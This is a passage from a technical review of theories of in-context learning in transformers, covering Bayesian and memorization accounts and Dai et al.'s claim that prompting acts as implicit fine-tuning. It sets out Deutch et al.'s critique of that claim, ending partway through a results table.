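$$p(\text{label }1)\;\propto\sum_{i:\;\text{label}_i=1}\exp\Big(-c\,\Big\lVert \tilde w_q-\frac{\tilde w_i}{1+\sigma^2}\Big\rVert^2\Big).$$

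For items with eight entries and a noise variance of $\sigma^2=0.5$, the constant $c$ is 7.2. If the squared distance from the query is 0.1 for an item with label 1 and 0.5 for an item with label 0, the probability of label 1 is 95 per cent. The memorizing predictor uses a similar formula but compares the query with items stored from training and doesn't use the examples.

This copying rule is kernel smoothing with weights that sum to one, so it closely resembles one functional gradient step from zero. One softmax attention layer could compute it. But it does not correct its errors over several steps, so when the training data favour copying, "gradient descent" is not a very informative description of the in-context learning that results.

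In-context learning can also disappear during training (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *The transient nature of emergent in-context learning in transformers*). A network may first learn to use the examples in its prompt and later come to rely on what it has stored in its weights, even though its training data haven't changed. The algorithm a network uses therefore depends on how long it is trained as well as on the distribution of its training data.

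### The Bayesian account

The best-known rival to the gradient-descent account starts from the same weighted average. In *An explanation of in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) proposed that pretraining gives a language model a prior over hidden tasks, and that the examples in a prompt help the model locate the right one. In symbols,

$$p(\text{next word}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{tasks}}p(\text{next word}\mid\text{task, prompt})\;p(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt}).$$

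In the translation prompt, "sea otter => loutre de mer" makes "translate into French" far more probable than "translate into German" or "give the Latin name". After two such examples, nearly all the probability is on French, and the model translates "cheese" as "fromage" because it learned French during training. This is consistent with GPT-3 recognising tasks from its training rather than learning them afresh, a possibility that Brown and colleagues left open.

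Raventós and colleagues think their results limit this account. Their networks behaved like Bayesian predictors when there were few training tasks. Above the threshold, the networks solved tasks with zero probability under the training distribution, so the researchers call this behaviour "non-Bayesian".

Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with calling ridge regression non-Bayesian, because it is Bayesian with a Gaussian prior over all possible tasks. Training on a finite list of tasks can produce this prior even though a prior over the list would give a lower training error. Their explanation is that networks tend to learn simple solutions first. Ridge regression is a short program however many tasks there are, whereas a predictor that memorizes 512 tasks with eight inputs each has to store 4,096 numbers.

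They turned this into a formula and tested it on regression, classification and a balls-and-urns task. In the urn task, each prompt is a sequence of coloured balls from one urn, and the network predicts the next colour. Suppose there are two colours and two training urns, one with 90 per cent red balls and the other with 10 per cent, and a prompt shows three red balls and one blue. The memorizing predictor puts nearly all the weight on the 90 per cent urn and gives red a probability of 0.89. The generalizing predictor, which allows for every possible urn, adds one to each colour's count and gives red $4/6\approx0.67$. Neither calculation uses gradient descent.

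Wurgaft and colleagues model a trained transformer's prediction as a mixture of these two predictors. The share of the memorizing predictor is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, where

$$\eta=\gamma\,t^{\,1-\alpha}\,(L_G-L_M)-\log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $t$ is the number of training steps, $L_M$ and $L_G$ are the losses of the memorizing and generalizing predictors on the training data, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are their complexities. Complexity in the strict sense cannot be computed, so $K_M$ and $K_G$ are estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to a transformer's outputs.

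At the start of training, the complexity term dominates and the transformer generalizes. The loss term grows with training, so if memorizing lowers the loss, this term eventually outweighs the complexity term and the transformer memorizes. This explains why in-context learning can fade. Adding tasks delays the switch because the longer list of tasks is more complex and because the two predictors' losses become more alike. With $\alpha=0.5$, doubling only the complexity term would make the switch happen four times later. If the losses became nearly equal, the switch might never happen.

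With three parameters fitted to each set of eleven training runs, the formula's predictions explained on average 97 per cent of the variance in the regression transformers' outputs and agreed with the classification transformers 92 per cent of the time. The predictions also matched outputs under training conditions not used in the fit. Wider networks memorized more, and their fitted penalty on complexity was smaller. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that greater capacity can raise the threshold.

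The fit has weaknesses. In three classification conditions, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the estimated size of the generalizing program by five to get good results. With a constant learning rate, many networks did not reach the full memorization that the formula predicts. The fit covers only prompts built from training tasks. Because it uses only the transformer's outputs, it cannot show how the transformer computes either predictor.

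Wurgaft and colleagues also claim to refute Raventós and colleagues' finding that, above the threshold, more training moves a network only towards ridge regression. They compared the network's distance from ridge regression with its distance from the memorizing predictor. In regression with 256 and 512 tasks, the network approached both predictors over 100,000 steps, but approached the memorizing one faster. They think such networks would probably turn away from ridge eventually.

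The evidence for a refutation is limited. Even the smaller of Raventós and colleagues' networks had a threshold above 2,000 tasks, and they saw no reversal above it in up to two million training steps. Wurgaft and colleagues used a much weaker test, counting a network as past the threshold if it still generalized after 100,000 steps. The networks also differ, so the numbers of tasks aren't strictly comparable. But no finite experiment can rule out a later reversal, which could take extremely long under the new formula. When there are many tasks, the two groups' predictions may be hard to tell apart in practice.

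### Common tasks and unusual ones

Training data can differ in the spread of their tasks as well as the number. Azizian and Hasan study how this spread affects what a transformer can learn in context. They focus on heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme tasks are more common than under a Gaussian.

They prove that the Bayesian predictor's error on a task $\theta^*$ after $n$ examples has a bound whose leading part is proportional to

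$$\frac{1}{n}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)},$$

where $\pi(\theta^*)$ is the density of the training distribution at that task. The rarer the task was in training, the more examples it takes to identify. For a task ten standard deviations from the mean, the logarithm is about 51 under a Gaussian distribution. Under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, it is about 10. Judged by this term alone, the heavy-tailed distribution needs about a fifth as many examples.

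However, a finite sample of tasks represents a heavy-tailed distribution less reliably, because a few extreme tasks can have a large influence. A second theorem bounds the resulting gap between training error and error on new tasks. The gap shrinks as the number of tasks grows, but heavier tails weaken the guarantee.

Azizian and Hasan then trained transformers on regression with up to 64 examples and tested them on tasks whose mean they shifted away from zero. With an unlimited supply of training tasks, a Gaussian training distribution worked best for small shifts and a heavy-tailed one for large shifts. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed distribution lost its advantage. The first theorem assumes an already optimal predictor, so these experiments are needed to connect it to trained networks. Their results agree with the theorem in direction.

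They found that dependence within a prompt had a similar effect in random processes whose past values influence later ones. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 roughly tripled the error for the process with the longest memory and barely changed it for the one with the shortest. Text also has long-range dependence, so language may require more training tasks than regression with independent examples does.

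### What the weighted average leaves open

These experiments mainly show which answer a transformer approaches, but many algorithms can compute the same Bayesian answer. In the example with one observation and Gaussian tasks, the result of one gradient step equaled the Bayesian estimate. On larger problems, repeated gradient steps on the ridge loss converge to the Bayesian answer, and so do the second-order methods that deep transformers may use.

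The probing results have the same limitation. If we expand the squares in the formula for the weights, we see that the weights depend on the examples only through $X^{\top}X$ and $X^{\top}y$. A memorizing predictor therefore needs $X^{\top}y$, as gradient descent does, so finding this quantity inside a network is not evidence against memorizing.

Gradient descent can also compute the memorizing predictor if the implicit model is different. The parameters of this model are the weights $p_1,\dots,p_M$ on a list of stored tasks, and the loss is the tasks' average squared error under these weights, divided by $2\sigma^2$. A variant called exponentiated gradient descent multiplies each weight by $e^{-\text{gradient}}$ and then rescales the weights to sum to one. With a step size of 1, this update is exactly Bayes' rule. In the example with tasks 1 and −1 and a target of 0.5, the update changes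 equal starting weights to 0.73 and 0.27, and the estimate is again 0.46.

If a network memorizes its training tasks, then it is not fitting a linear regression to the examples by ordinary gradient steps, as von Oswald and colleagues proposed for networks trained on regression. Memorization does not rule out every form of gradient descent, however. Their proposal could still hold for networks trained on enough tasks, subject to the doubts about faster methods. A deep transformer trained on few tasks gives different answers from the ones this procedure would give, even if it can express a gradient step.

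### Training on text

Nobody has yet shown which side of such a threshold a language model is on. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks or count them. The same model may have seen translation into French millions of times and never seen some other task, so it could recognise the first but have to learn the second from the prompt.

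A related question, whether the training text leads a language model to rely on its prompt or on its weights, is easier to answer. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue that training puts less pressure on a model to store information that its context already supplies. They pretrained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on the same amount of text from long books, but varied the context window, which is the amount of text a model can use at once. Performance on language-understanding tests and on questions without supporting documents peaked at a window of about 2,000 tokens and declined at longer windows.

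Changing the window length affects more than the amount of useful information, so their fine-tuning experiment is the cleaner test. They fine-tuned Qwen3, a family of pretrained language models, at five sizes of up to 14 billion weights. They put eight documents before every question and varied only whether none, four or eight of them concerned the question's subject. Training with a larger number of relevant documents improved answers when the test documents supported the correct answer, but worsened them when there were no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer. As with bursty data in classification, models came to depend on the prompt when it was useful in training.

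The effect also depended on the task. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained small models from scratch. For simple operations on bits and strings, putting more examples in each training prompt made the models rely more on those examples, and examples of a wrong rule could then easily mislead them. For arithmetic modulo 10, extra examples made no difference. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that a model comes to depend on examples only where using them is simpler than learning the rule. This idea resembles the trade-off between loss and complexity in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula.

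## Dai et al.: prompting as hidden fine-tuning in GPT models

Most of the experiments so far tested networks on the same kind of problem they were trained on. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead claimed that the strong correspondence holds in GPT models pretrained on ordinary text. They described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, in which the model computes something like gradients from the examples in a prompt and attention applies them to the model itself.

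Dai and colleagues used an algebraic identity and measurements on two pretrained GPT models to argue that prompting is a hidden form of fine-tuning. The identity is correct for a simplified form of attention, but it would hold whatever the model had learned, so the measurements are the main evidence for the claim.

### A trained layer as attention over its training data

Take one linear layer inside a network, with output $y=Wx$. For each training example, back-propagation gives the derivative of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the layer's output. Multiplying this by minus the learning rate gives the error signal

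$$e_i=-\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}.$$

By the chain rule, a gradient step on example $i$ adds the outer product $e_i x_i^{\top}$ to the weights. After $N$ examples, the layer's output for a new input $x$ is

$$Wx=\Big(W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i x_i^{\top}\Big)x=W_0x+\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i\cdot x)\,e_i .$$

The last sum is linear attention, with the past inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query. A trained linear layer therefore returns its initial output plus linear attention over its training examples.

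We can check this on the regression examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1 on the average error. The error signals are 0.1 and 0.2. For the query 3, the attention sum is $3\times0.1+6\times0.2=1.5$, which equals the updated weight times the query, $0.5\times3$. A second step adds two more pairs of inputs and error signals, with the same inputs but smaller error signals of 0.075 and 0.15. These add 1.125 to the prediction, for a total of 2.625, which also matches ordinary gradient descent.

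Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, call this the dual form of the layer. They trace the mathematics to 1964 work on the perceptron, an early neural network. They wanted to know which training examples a network uses for a particular output. For an image classifier trained on 3,000 batches of 128 handwritten digits, each layer's attention sum runs over 384,000 stored pairs.

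### The same equation read backwards

Dai and colleagues start from attention and reason in the opposite direction. Let $X'$ contain the vectors of the example tokens as they enter an attention head, and let $X$ contain those of the query text. If $q$ is the query vector at the last token, the head's output is

$$W_V[X';X]\;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_K[X';X])^{\top}q}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

They drop the softmax and the scaling by $\sqrt d$. The output then splits into one part from the query text and one from the examples:

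$$W_VX(W_KX)^{\top}q+W_VX'(W_KX')^{\top}q=(W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}+\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}})\,q,$$

$$\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}=\sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^{\top}.$$

When the prompt contains no examples, only the matrix $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ remains, so Dai et al. treat it as the initial weights. Each example token adds an outer product of its value and its key, which has the same form as $e_ix_i^{\top}$. By analogy, they call the value vectors meta-gradients and the pretrained model a meta-optimizer. In the translation prompt, each token of "sea otter => loutre de mer" adds one such product, and the head applies the sum when the model reaches "cheese =>".

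The update $\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ is the same whatever query follows, because earlier tokens in a GPT model cannot attend to later ones. This satisfies one condition in Shen and colleagues' definition of equivalence. But the "initial weights" $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ come from the query text, so they differ between "cheese =>" and "plush giraffe =>", whereas fine-tuning starts from the same weights for every query.

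This difference matters because the fine-tuning in the comparison changes $W_K$ and $W_V$, which also act on the query text. Suppose the query text is a single number $x$ and both weights are 1. Without examples, the head's matrix is $x^2$. If fine-tuning raises both weights by 10 per cent, the matrix becomes $1.21x^2$, an increase of 0.21 for $x=1$ and 0.84 for $x=2$. Examples in the prompt would add the same amount for both values of $x$. Prompting and this kind of fine-tuning can therefore have the same effect on one query but different effects on another, even with linear attention.

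### What the simplifications leave out

Dai and colleagues present their derivation as a qualitative analysis and acknowledge that standard attention may work in a more complex way. The softmax makes the attention weights add up to one, so examples take attention away from the query text. If a share $\lambda$ of the attention falls on the examples, the output is

$$(1-\lambda)\,o_{\text{query}}+\lambda\,o_{\text{examples}},$$

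where $o_{\text{query}}$ is the output from the query text alone. With $\lambda=0.8$, the zero-shot part shrinks to a fifth of its size, whereas the simplified equation leaves it intact. The share $\lambda$ also depends on $q$, so the examples' effect is no longer one fixed matrix added to another. Dropping the softmax can also lower performance, as it did in the classification task of *Softmax ≥ Linear*.

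The derivation also applies to a single attention head in isolation, whereas a GPT layer combines several heads and passes the result through a feed-forward network. From the second layer onward, the vectors of the query text already contain information from the examples, so the first term is no longer the matrix that a zero-shot prompt would produce. Even an exact result for every head would not show that the whole model behaves like a fine-tuned one.

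Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, put the softmax back. They use a function $\phi$ that turns each vector into a longer list of features, chosen so that $\phi(a)\cdot\phi(b)=e^{a\cdot b}$. Their implicit model is $f(z)=W\phi(z)$, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{\eta D}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i^{\top}W\phi(k_i),$$

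where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the keys and values of the example tokens. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\frac1D\sum_i v_i\phi(k_i)^{\top}$ to $W$. Applied to $\phi(q)$, this gives $\frac1D\sum_i e^{k_i\cdot q}v_i$, which is the examples' part of the softmax output if $D$ is the softmax denominator.

The softmax denominator $D$ depends on the query, although Ren and Liu describe it as a constant. If the head attends to two tokens with keys 1 and 0, $D$ is about 3.7 for a query of 1 and about 8.4 for a query of 2. Each query therefore needs its own version of the loss, and no single gradient step gives the softmax output for all of them. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) nevertheless presents the theorem as "confirming the ICL–GD equivalence for softmax attention".

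### Whether the value vectors are gradients

Every gradient step on a linear layer is a sum of outer products, but some such sums are not gradient steps on any loss that measures performance at the task. Irie and colleagues prove the equality between attention and a linear layer for arbitrary keys and values. Gradient descent is the special case in which the values are error signals. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) states the same condition for memory layers, where writing an outer product into the layer's matrix is a gradient descent step if the value is the negative gradient at the layer's output times the step size.

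Dai and colleagues do not show that the value vectors in a GPT model meet this condition. The value vectors in von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built layer do meet it, apart from the sign, because that layer's value matrix computes the errors. A GPT model learns its value matrix by training on next-word prediction, which does not require the matrix to compute errors on the examples in a prompt. Ren and Liu similarly object that the comparison is "more of a formal resemblance" because it specifies neither the loss nor the training data of the supposed gradient descent.

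It is always possible to supply a loss afterwards. *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (2025) obtains the linear attention update as one gradient step on

$$\mathcal{L}(S)=-\,v^{\top}Sk,$$

where $S$ is the matrix that the update changes. Strictly speaking, then, every value vector is the negative gradient of some loss at the layer's output. But the same formula works for any pair of vectors, including random ones, so it says nothing about what a particular head has learned.

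Unlike the losses people usually train on, this loss has no minimum, and its gradient stays the same however good the current weights are. Here is how it compares with squared error on the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), using the inputs as keys and the targets as values. In both cases, training starts from a weight of 0 with a step size of 0.1 on the average loss, and the correct weight is 2.

| Steps taken | Weight, squared error | Weight, inner-product loss |
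|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 2.50 |

Both losses give the same first step because, with a weight of 0, the error on each example is minus the target. After that, the steps shrink under squared error as the weight approaches 2, whereas the inner-product loss keeps increasing it by 0.5 and overshoots. If a deep transformer's computation counts as gradient descent because it corrects errors step by step, the value vectors in later layers would have to reflect the errors that remain after earlier layers, but the dual form doesn't show whether they do.

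An older interpretation of the same algebra involves no error signal. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes linear attention as an associative memory, which stores each value under its key by adding their outer product and retrieves the value when given a similar key. This way of storing values is a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between things that occur together. Gradient descent on squared error gives a different rule, the delta rule, which first subtracts from the value what the memory already returns for that key.

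A head that works as a memory could still help with the translation prompt. It might store a value that makes French words more likely, with the "=>" symbol as its key, and retrieve that value at the "=>" after "cheese". The examples would then improve the answer without the head computing any error or gradient.

One can therefore accept that a prompt temporarily changes a matrix without accepting that it does so by gradient descent. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) reviews a family of networks in which one part, whose own weights stay fixed after training, continually rewrites a matrix of "fast weights" that serves as short-term memory. Different networks in the family use different rules for rewriting the matrix.

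The change in the matrix also doesn't determine which keys and values produced it. Irie and colleagues point out that the same trained layer can be written as attention in several ways. In the small example, the weight 0.5 could come from the keys 1 and 2 with the values 0.1 and 0.2, or from the single key 1 with the value 0.5. Even if $\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ equaled a gradient step, its individual value vectors might not be the gradients for individual examples.

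Dai and colleagues' identity also holds for a prompt that is just a shopping list, or for an untrained GPT model with random weights, so it cannot be used to distinguish a model that learns from its prompt from one that doesn't. *Learning without training* (2025) notes that its own method of rewriting a prompt as a change of weights is likewise valid for any prompt and before any training.

### Comparing prompts with fine-tuning

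Dai and colleagues tested their account on two pretrained GPT models from the fairseq software library, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. They used six classification datasets. For SST2, MR and SST5, the model classifies reviews by sentiment, using two labels for SST2 and MR and five for SST5, from "terrible" to "great". For Subj, it classifies sentences as subjective or objective. For AGNews, it sorts news articles into four topics, and for CB, it judges whether a statement is true, false or neither, given a passage.

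Each prompt contained up to 32 examples. For comparison, Dai et al. fine-tuned the model on the same examples and then gave it the query alone. To keep the fine-tuning close to the derivation, they changed only the key and value matrices and made a single pass through the examples. They also kept the examples in the same order as in the prompt, because a GPT model's answers depend on that order.

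For each dataset, Dai et al. chose the best of seven random seeds for in-context learning and searched 36 learning rates for fine-tuning. For the smaller model, the chosen rates ranged from 0.00016 on SST5 to 0.2 on AGNews. On SST5, none of the 36 rates produced a fine-tuned model that beat the zero-shot model, so they searched more finely until they found one that did. They therefore compared in-context learning with a version of gradient descent tuned separately for each dataset. A prompt has no adjustable learning rate, and a full theory would have to explain why the size of the meta-gradients should match the learning rate chosen for fine-tuning.

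#### Recall of fine-tuning's corrections

Their first measurement concerns the answers. It takes the queries that the zero-shot model gets wrong and the fine-tuned model gets right, and counts how many of them in-context learning also gets right:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\#\{\text{zero-shot wrong, fine-tuning right, in-context right}\}}{\#\{\text{zero-shot wrong, fine-tuning right}\}}.$$

Averaged over the datasets, in-context learning made 85.56 per cent of the corrections that fine-tuning made with the smaller model and 89.39 per cent with the larger one.

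High recall is weak evidence here because in-context learning was often much more accurate than fine-tuning. On SST2, the smaller model reached 92.7 per cent accuracy with examples in the prompt and 73.9 per cent after fine-tuning. A method that corrects most errors will also correct most of the errors that another method corrects, even if the two have nothing else in common.

Suppose the zero-shot model misclassifies 300 of 1,000 reviews, and in-context learning corrects 240 of these errors while fine-tuning corrects 50. Even if the two sets of corrections are unrelated, in-context learning will make about 40 of fine-tuning's 50 corrections, a recall of 80 per cent. Those 40 are only 17 per cent of in-context learning's 240 corrections. To show a connection between the two methods, recall would have to be well above the share of all zero-shot errors that in-context learning corrects, which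 is 80 per cent in this example.

In-context learning's accuracy on SST2 is 18.8 percentage points higher than fine-tuning's, so the two methods must label at least 18.8 per cent of the reviews differently. By Shen and colleagues' definition, this version of fine-tuning is not equivalent to in-context learning on SST2. A different learning rate or more passes might bring them closer, but the experiment doesn't test that.

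#### Changes inside the model

The other three measurements look inside the model. For two of them, there is a simple random baseline.

| Measurement | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 |
| Agreement on which training tokens get attention | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 |

The first row is the cosine score that Deutch and colleagues later reused. If $h$ is the output of an attention layer at the last token of the query, the score for that layer is

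$$\cos\big(h_{\mathrm{ICL}}-h_{\mathrm{ZSL}},\;h_{\mathrm{FT}}-h_{\mathrm{ZSL}}\big),$$

where the subscripts stand for in-context learning, zero-shot and fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues average this over queries and layers. In practice they rescaled each output to length one before subtracting, a step that Deutch and colleagues later showed to be misleading when they corrected the metrics and applied them to untrained models.

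A cosine of 0.186 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, and 0.225 to about 77 degrees, so the two changes appear closer to perpendicular than to parallel. They are still much better aligned than random directions, which typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero in a space with 1,000 dimensions.

But random directions are an easy baseline to beat. Both methods use the same examples and labels, so both probably make words like "Positive" and "Negative" more likely as the next word. That alone would tend to move the output in a similar direction, whatever mechanism each method used. A comparison with another way of adapting the model to the task would be more informative.

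Attention-map similarity is the cosine between two sets of attention scores, taken before the softmax, from the last token to the query text. Scores for the examples are left out because the fine-tuned model's prompt doesn't contain them. Dai and colleagues found that, on average, the scores under in-context learning were more similar to those of the zero-shot model after fine-tuning than before it. When Deutch and colleagues repeated this measurement on the smaller model, the average similarity after fine-tuning was 0.435.

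The last measurement comes closest to testing the dual form. According to the dual form, a fine-tuned layer attends to its past training inputs, even though they are not in the prompt. Dai and colleagues therefore recorded the attention query vector of every training token during fine-tuning. They took the inner product of each vector with the query vector of the last token in the new query, and treated the result as fine-tuning's attention to that training token. For in-context learning, they used the ordinary attention from the last token to the same tokens in the prompt.

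They compared the two rankings of the tokens by Kendall's rank correlation, which counts pairs of tokens. If the two methods put $P_c$ pairs in the same order and $P_d$ pairs in opposite orders, the score for $N$ tokens is

$$\frac{P_c-P_d}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

Four tokens form six pairs, so agreement on four pairs and disagreement on two gives a score of 0.33. The smaller model's average of 0.193 means the rankings agreed on about 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The score was positive on every dataset, from 0.151 on SST5 to 0.274 on CB.

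That agreement is real but modest, and it may have a simpler explanation. Tokens with similar content tend to have similar vectors, so a query about a film's acting might match the word "acting" in an example under either calculation. The test shows that the two rankings are related, but not that the prompt's value vectors act as gradients.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only classification tasks, and no model above 2.7 billion weights because larger models would have required storing too many internal results. Their measurements make it unlikely that prompting and fine-tuning affect these models in entirely unrelated ways. But the measurements support a much less specific claim than the paper makes, because two different methods of learning the same task could produce all of these results.

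### Attention with momentum

Dai and colleagues also used their account to design a new form of attention. If attention performs gradient descent, they reasoned, it might benefit from momentum, as ordinary training does. They added a running sum of past value vectors to the output at position $t$:

$$\sum_i a_i v_i+\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\beta^{\,t-i}v_i,$$

where $a_i$ are the usual softmax weights and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the three most recent values before the current one would have extra weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

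They trained two GPT models from scratch, one with momentum and one without. Each had 350 million weights and trained for 500,000 steps on roughly 260 billion tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Momentum reduced it by less than one per cent on validation texts of every length they tried, for example from 15.14 to 15.02 on texts of 1,024 tokens.

The effect on in-context learning was larger. Average accuracy on six datasets, with up to 32 examples per prompt, rose from 51.9 to 54.7 per cent. The gains ranged from 0.3 percentage points on PIQA, a multiple-choice test of physical common sense, to 6.3 on IMDB film reviews. With only one model of each kind, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would recur if both were retrained from different random starting weights.

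Dai and colleagues take the improvement as further support for their account. *Batch-ICL* (2024) also builds on the dual form, using it to make in-context learning independent of the order of the examples. But a design can work for reasons other than the analogy that inspired it. Dai and colleagues themselves note that their extra term makes attention favour recent tokens, which earlier work had already found to help language models.

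The extra term also doesn't correspond to momentum in the dual form. In that form, an example changes the weights by the outer product $v_ik_i^{\top}$, so carrying over part of that change would add $\beta^{\,t-i}(k_i\cdot q)\,v_i$ to the output. Dai and colleagues' term omits the factor $k_i\cdot q$, so it adds the same vector whatever the query is. It therefore shifts the layer's output instead of further changing the matrix that multiplies the query.

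## Deutch et al.: the same measurements on untrained models

Dai and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of random vectors. Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurements on the smaller of the two GPT models and added a stricter comparison with versions of the model whose attention layers had random weights. These versions can't learn from their prompts, yet by one of the two main measures, prompting and fine-tuning looked about as similar in them as in the trained model.

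Deutch et al. challenged the strong correspondence, the claim that in-context learning mimics fine-tuning of the transformer itself. The main evidence for this claim is Dai and colleagues' measurements, because most other evidence linking in-context learning to gradient descent came from restricted transformers trained directly on regression problems.

### Similarity created by normalization

Let $z$ be an attention layer's output in the zero-shot case, $z_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ its output with examples in the prompt, and $z_{\mathrm{FT}}$ its output after fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues' cosine score for these outputs, which we call output similarity, is meant to compare the changes $z_{\mathrm{ICL}}-z$ and $z_{\mathrm{FT}}-z$. But they rescaled all three vectors to length one before subtracting, which makes unrelated changes look similar.

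Deutch and colleagues show this with two independent random updates, $r$ and $r'$, each with three times the squared length of $z$. They set $z_{\mathrm{ICL}}=z+r$ and $z_{\mathrm{FT}}=z+r'$. In high dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and to $z$, so the cosine between the two updates is about 0.

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of $z+r$ is $\lVert z\rVert^2+3\lVert z\rVert^2=4\lVert z\rVert^2$, so $z+r$ is twice as long as $z$. After rescaling, the change is

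$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}=\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert},$$

and the other change is the same with $r'$ in place of $r$. Both now contain $-z$. The vectors $r-z$ and $r'-z$ each have length $2\lVert z\rVert$, and the only part of their inner product that doesn't vanish is $\lVert z\rVert^2$. The score is therefore

$$\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert\cdot 2\lVert z\rVert}=\frac14 .$$

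Three dimensions are enough to see it happen. Take $z=(1,0,0)$ and let the two updates point along the other two axes.

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Update | (0, 1.73, 0) | (0, 0, 1.73) |
| New output | (1, 1.73, 0) | (1, 0, 1.73) |
| Rescaled to length one | (0.5, 0.87, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0.87) |
| Rescaled output minus $z$ | (−0.5, 0.87, 0) | (−0.5, 0, 0.87) |

The updates in the first row have nothing in common. Those in the last row share the entry −0.5, and their cosine is 0.25.

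The size of the effect depends on the size of the updates. If both are $c$ times as long as $z$, the same algebra gives a score of

$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}\Big),$$

which is 0.15 for updates as long as $z$ and approaches 0.5 for very long ones. Two random updates about 1.2 times as long as $z$ would match the 0.186 that Dai and colleagues reported for this model. Their baseline gave no warning, because they describe it as randomly generated updates, and an update drawn at random has no reason to contain $-z$.

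The real changes may be shorter than these, so the calculation doesn't prove that the reported similarity was an artefact. To find out how much of it was, Deutch and colleagues measured the similarity with and without normalization. The average over the six datasets was 0.187 with normalization, almost exactly the original figure, and 0.102 without it. The largest relative drop was on Subj, from 0.18 to 0.06.

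### Comparing changes in attention

For the other measure, Dai and colleagues compared the attention scores after prompting with those after fine-tuning, rather than comparing how much each method changed them. If neither method changes the scores much, both sets remain close to the zero-shot scores and therefore to each other.

Suppose the query has two tokens, both with a zero-shot score of 10, and examples in the prompt raise the first score to 11 but leave the second at 10. The table shows how three possible results of fine-tuning would compare.

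| Scores after fine-tuning | Cosine of the scores | Cosine of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 11) | 0.995 | 0 |
| (9, 10) | 0.995 | −1 |
| (20, 10) | 0.963 | 1 |

A small change in exactly the wrong direction scores higher than a large change in exactly the right one. The size of the change depends on the learning rate, which the experimenter chooses. Deutch and colleagues therefore compare the changes from the zero-shot scores. We can call this measure map-change similarity.

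On the trained model, the average was 0.435 for the scores and 0.267 for the changes. The correction lowered the figure from 0.59 to 0.15 on SST2, a set of film reviews, but raised it slightly, from 0.48 to 0.50, on AGNews, a set of news articles.

### Models that cannot learn in context

Both corrected averages are still well above the averages for random vectors, but random vectors are an easy baseline to beat. A better baseline would keep the network and the examples but remove the ability to learn from a prompt.

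An untrained transformer meets this requirement, because in-context learning appears only through pretraining. If prompting and fine-tuning change an untrained model in similar ways, the similarity can't come from a learning algorithm acquired in training. Deutch and colleagues used two such models. In one, all the weights were random. The other kept the pretrained embeddings, which convert words to vectors and back and mark their positions, and the pretrained layer norms, which rescale vectors between operations, but its remaining weights were random.

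Deutch et al. applied ordinary gradient descent to both and reported results for five datasets, with the spread for each. The averages in the last row are a simple calculation from their figures.

| | Outputs: trained model | Outputs: trained embeddings only | Outputs: no training | Map changes: trained model | Map changes: trained embeddings only | Map changes: no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
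| SST2 | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.00 | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.04 |
| SST5 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.00 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.05 ± 0.03 |
| MR | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.00 | 0.18 ± 0.03 | 0.14 ± 0.05 | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.03 |
| Subj | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.20 ± 0.00 | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.07 | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
| CB | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.10 | 0.26 ± 0.05 |
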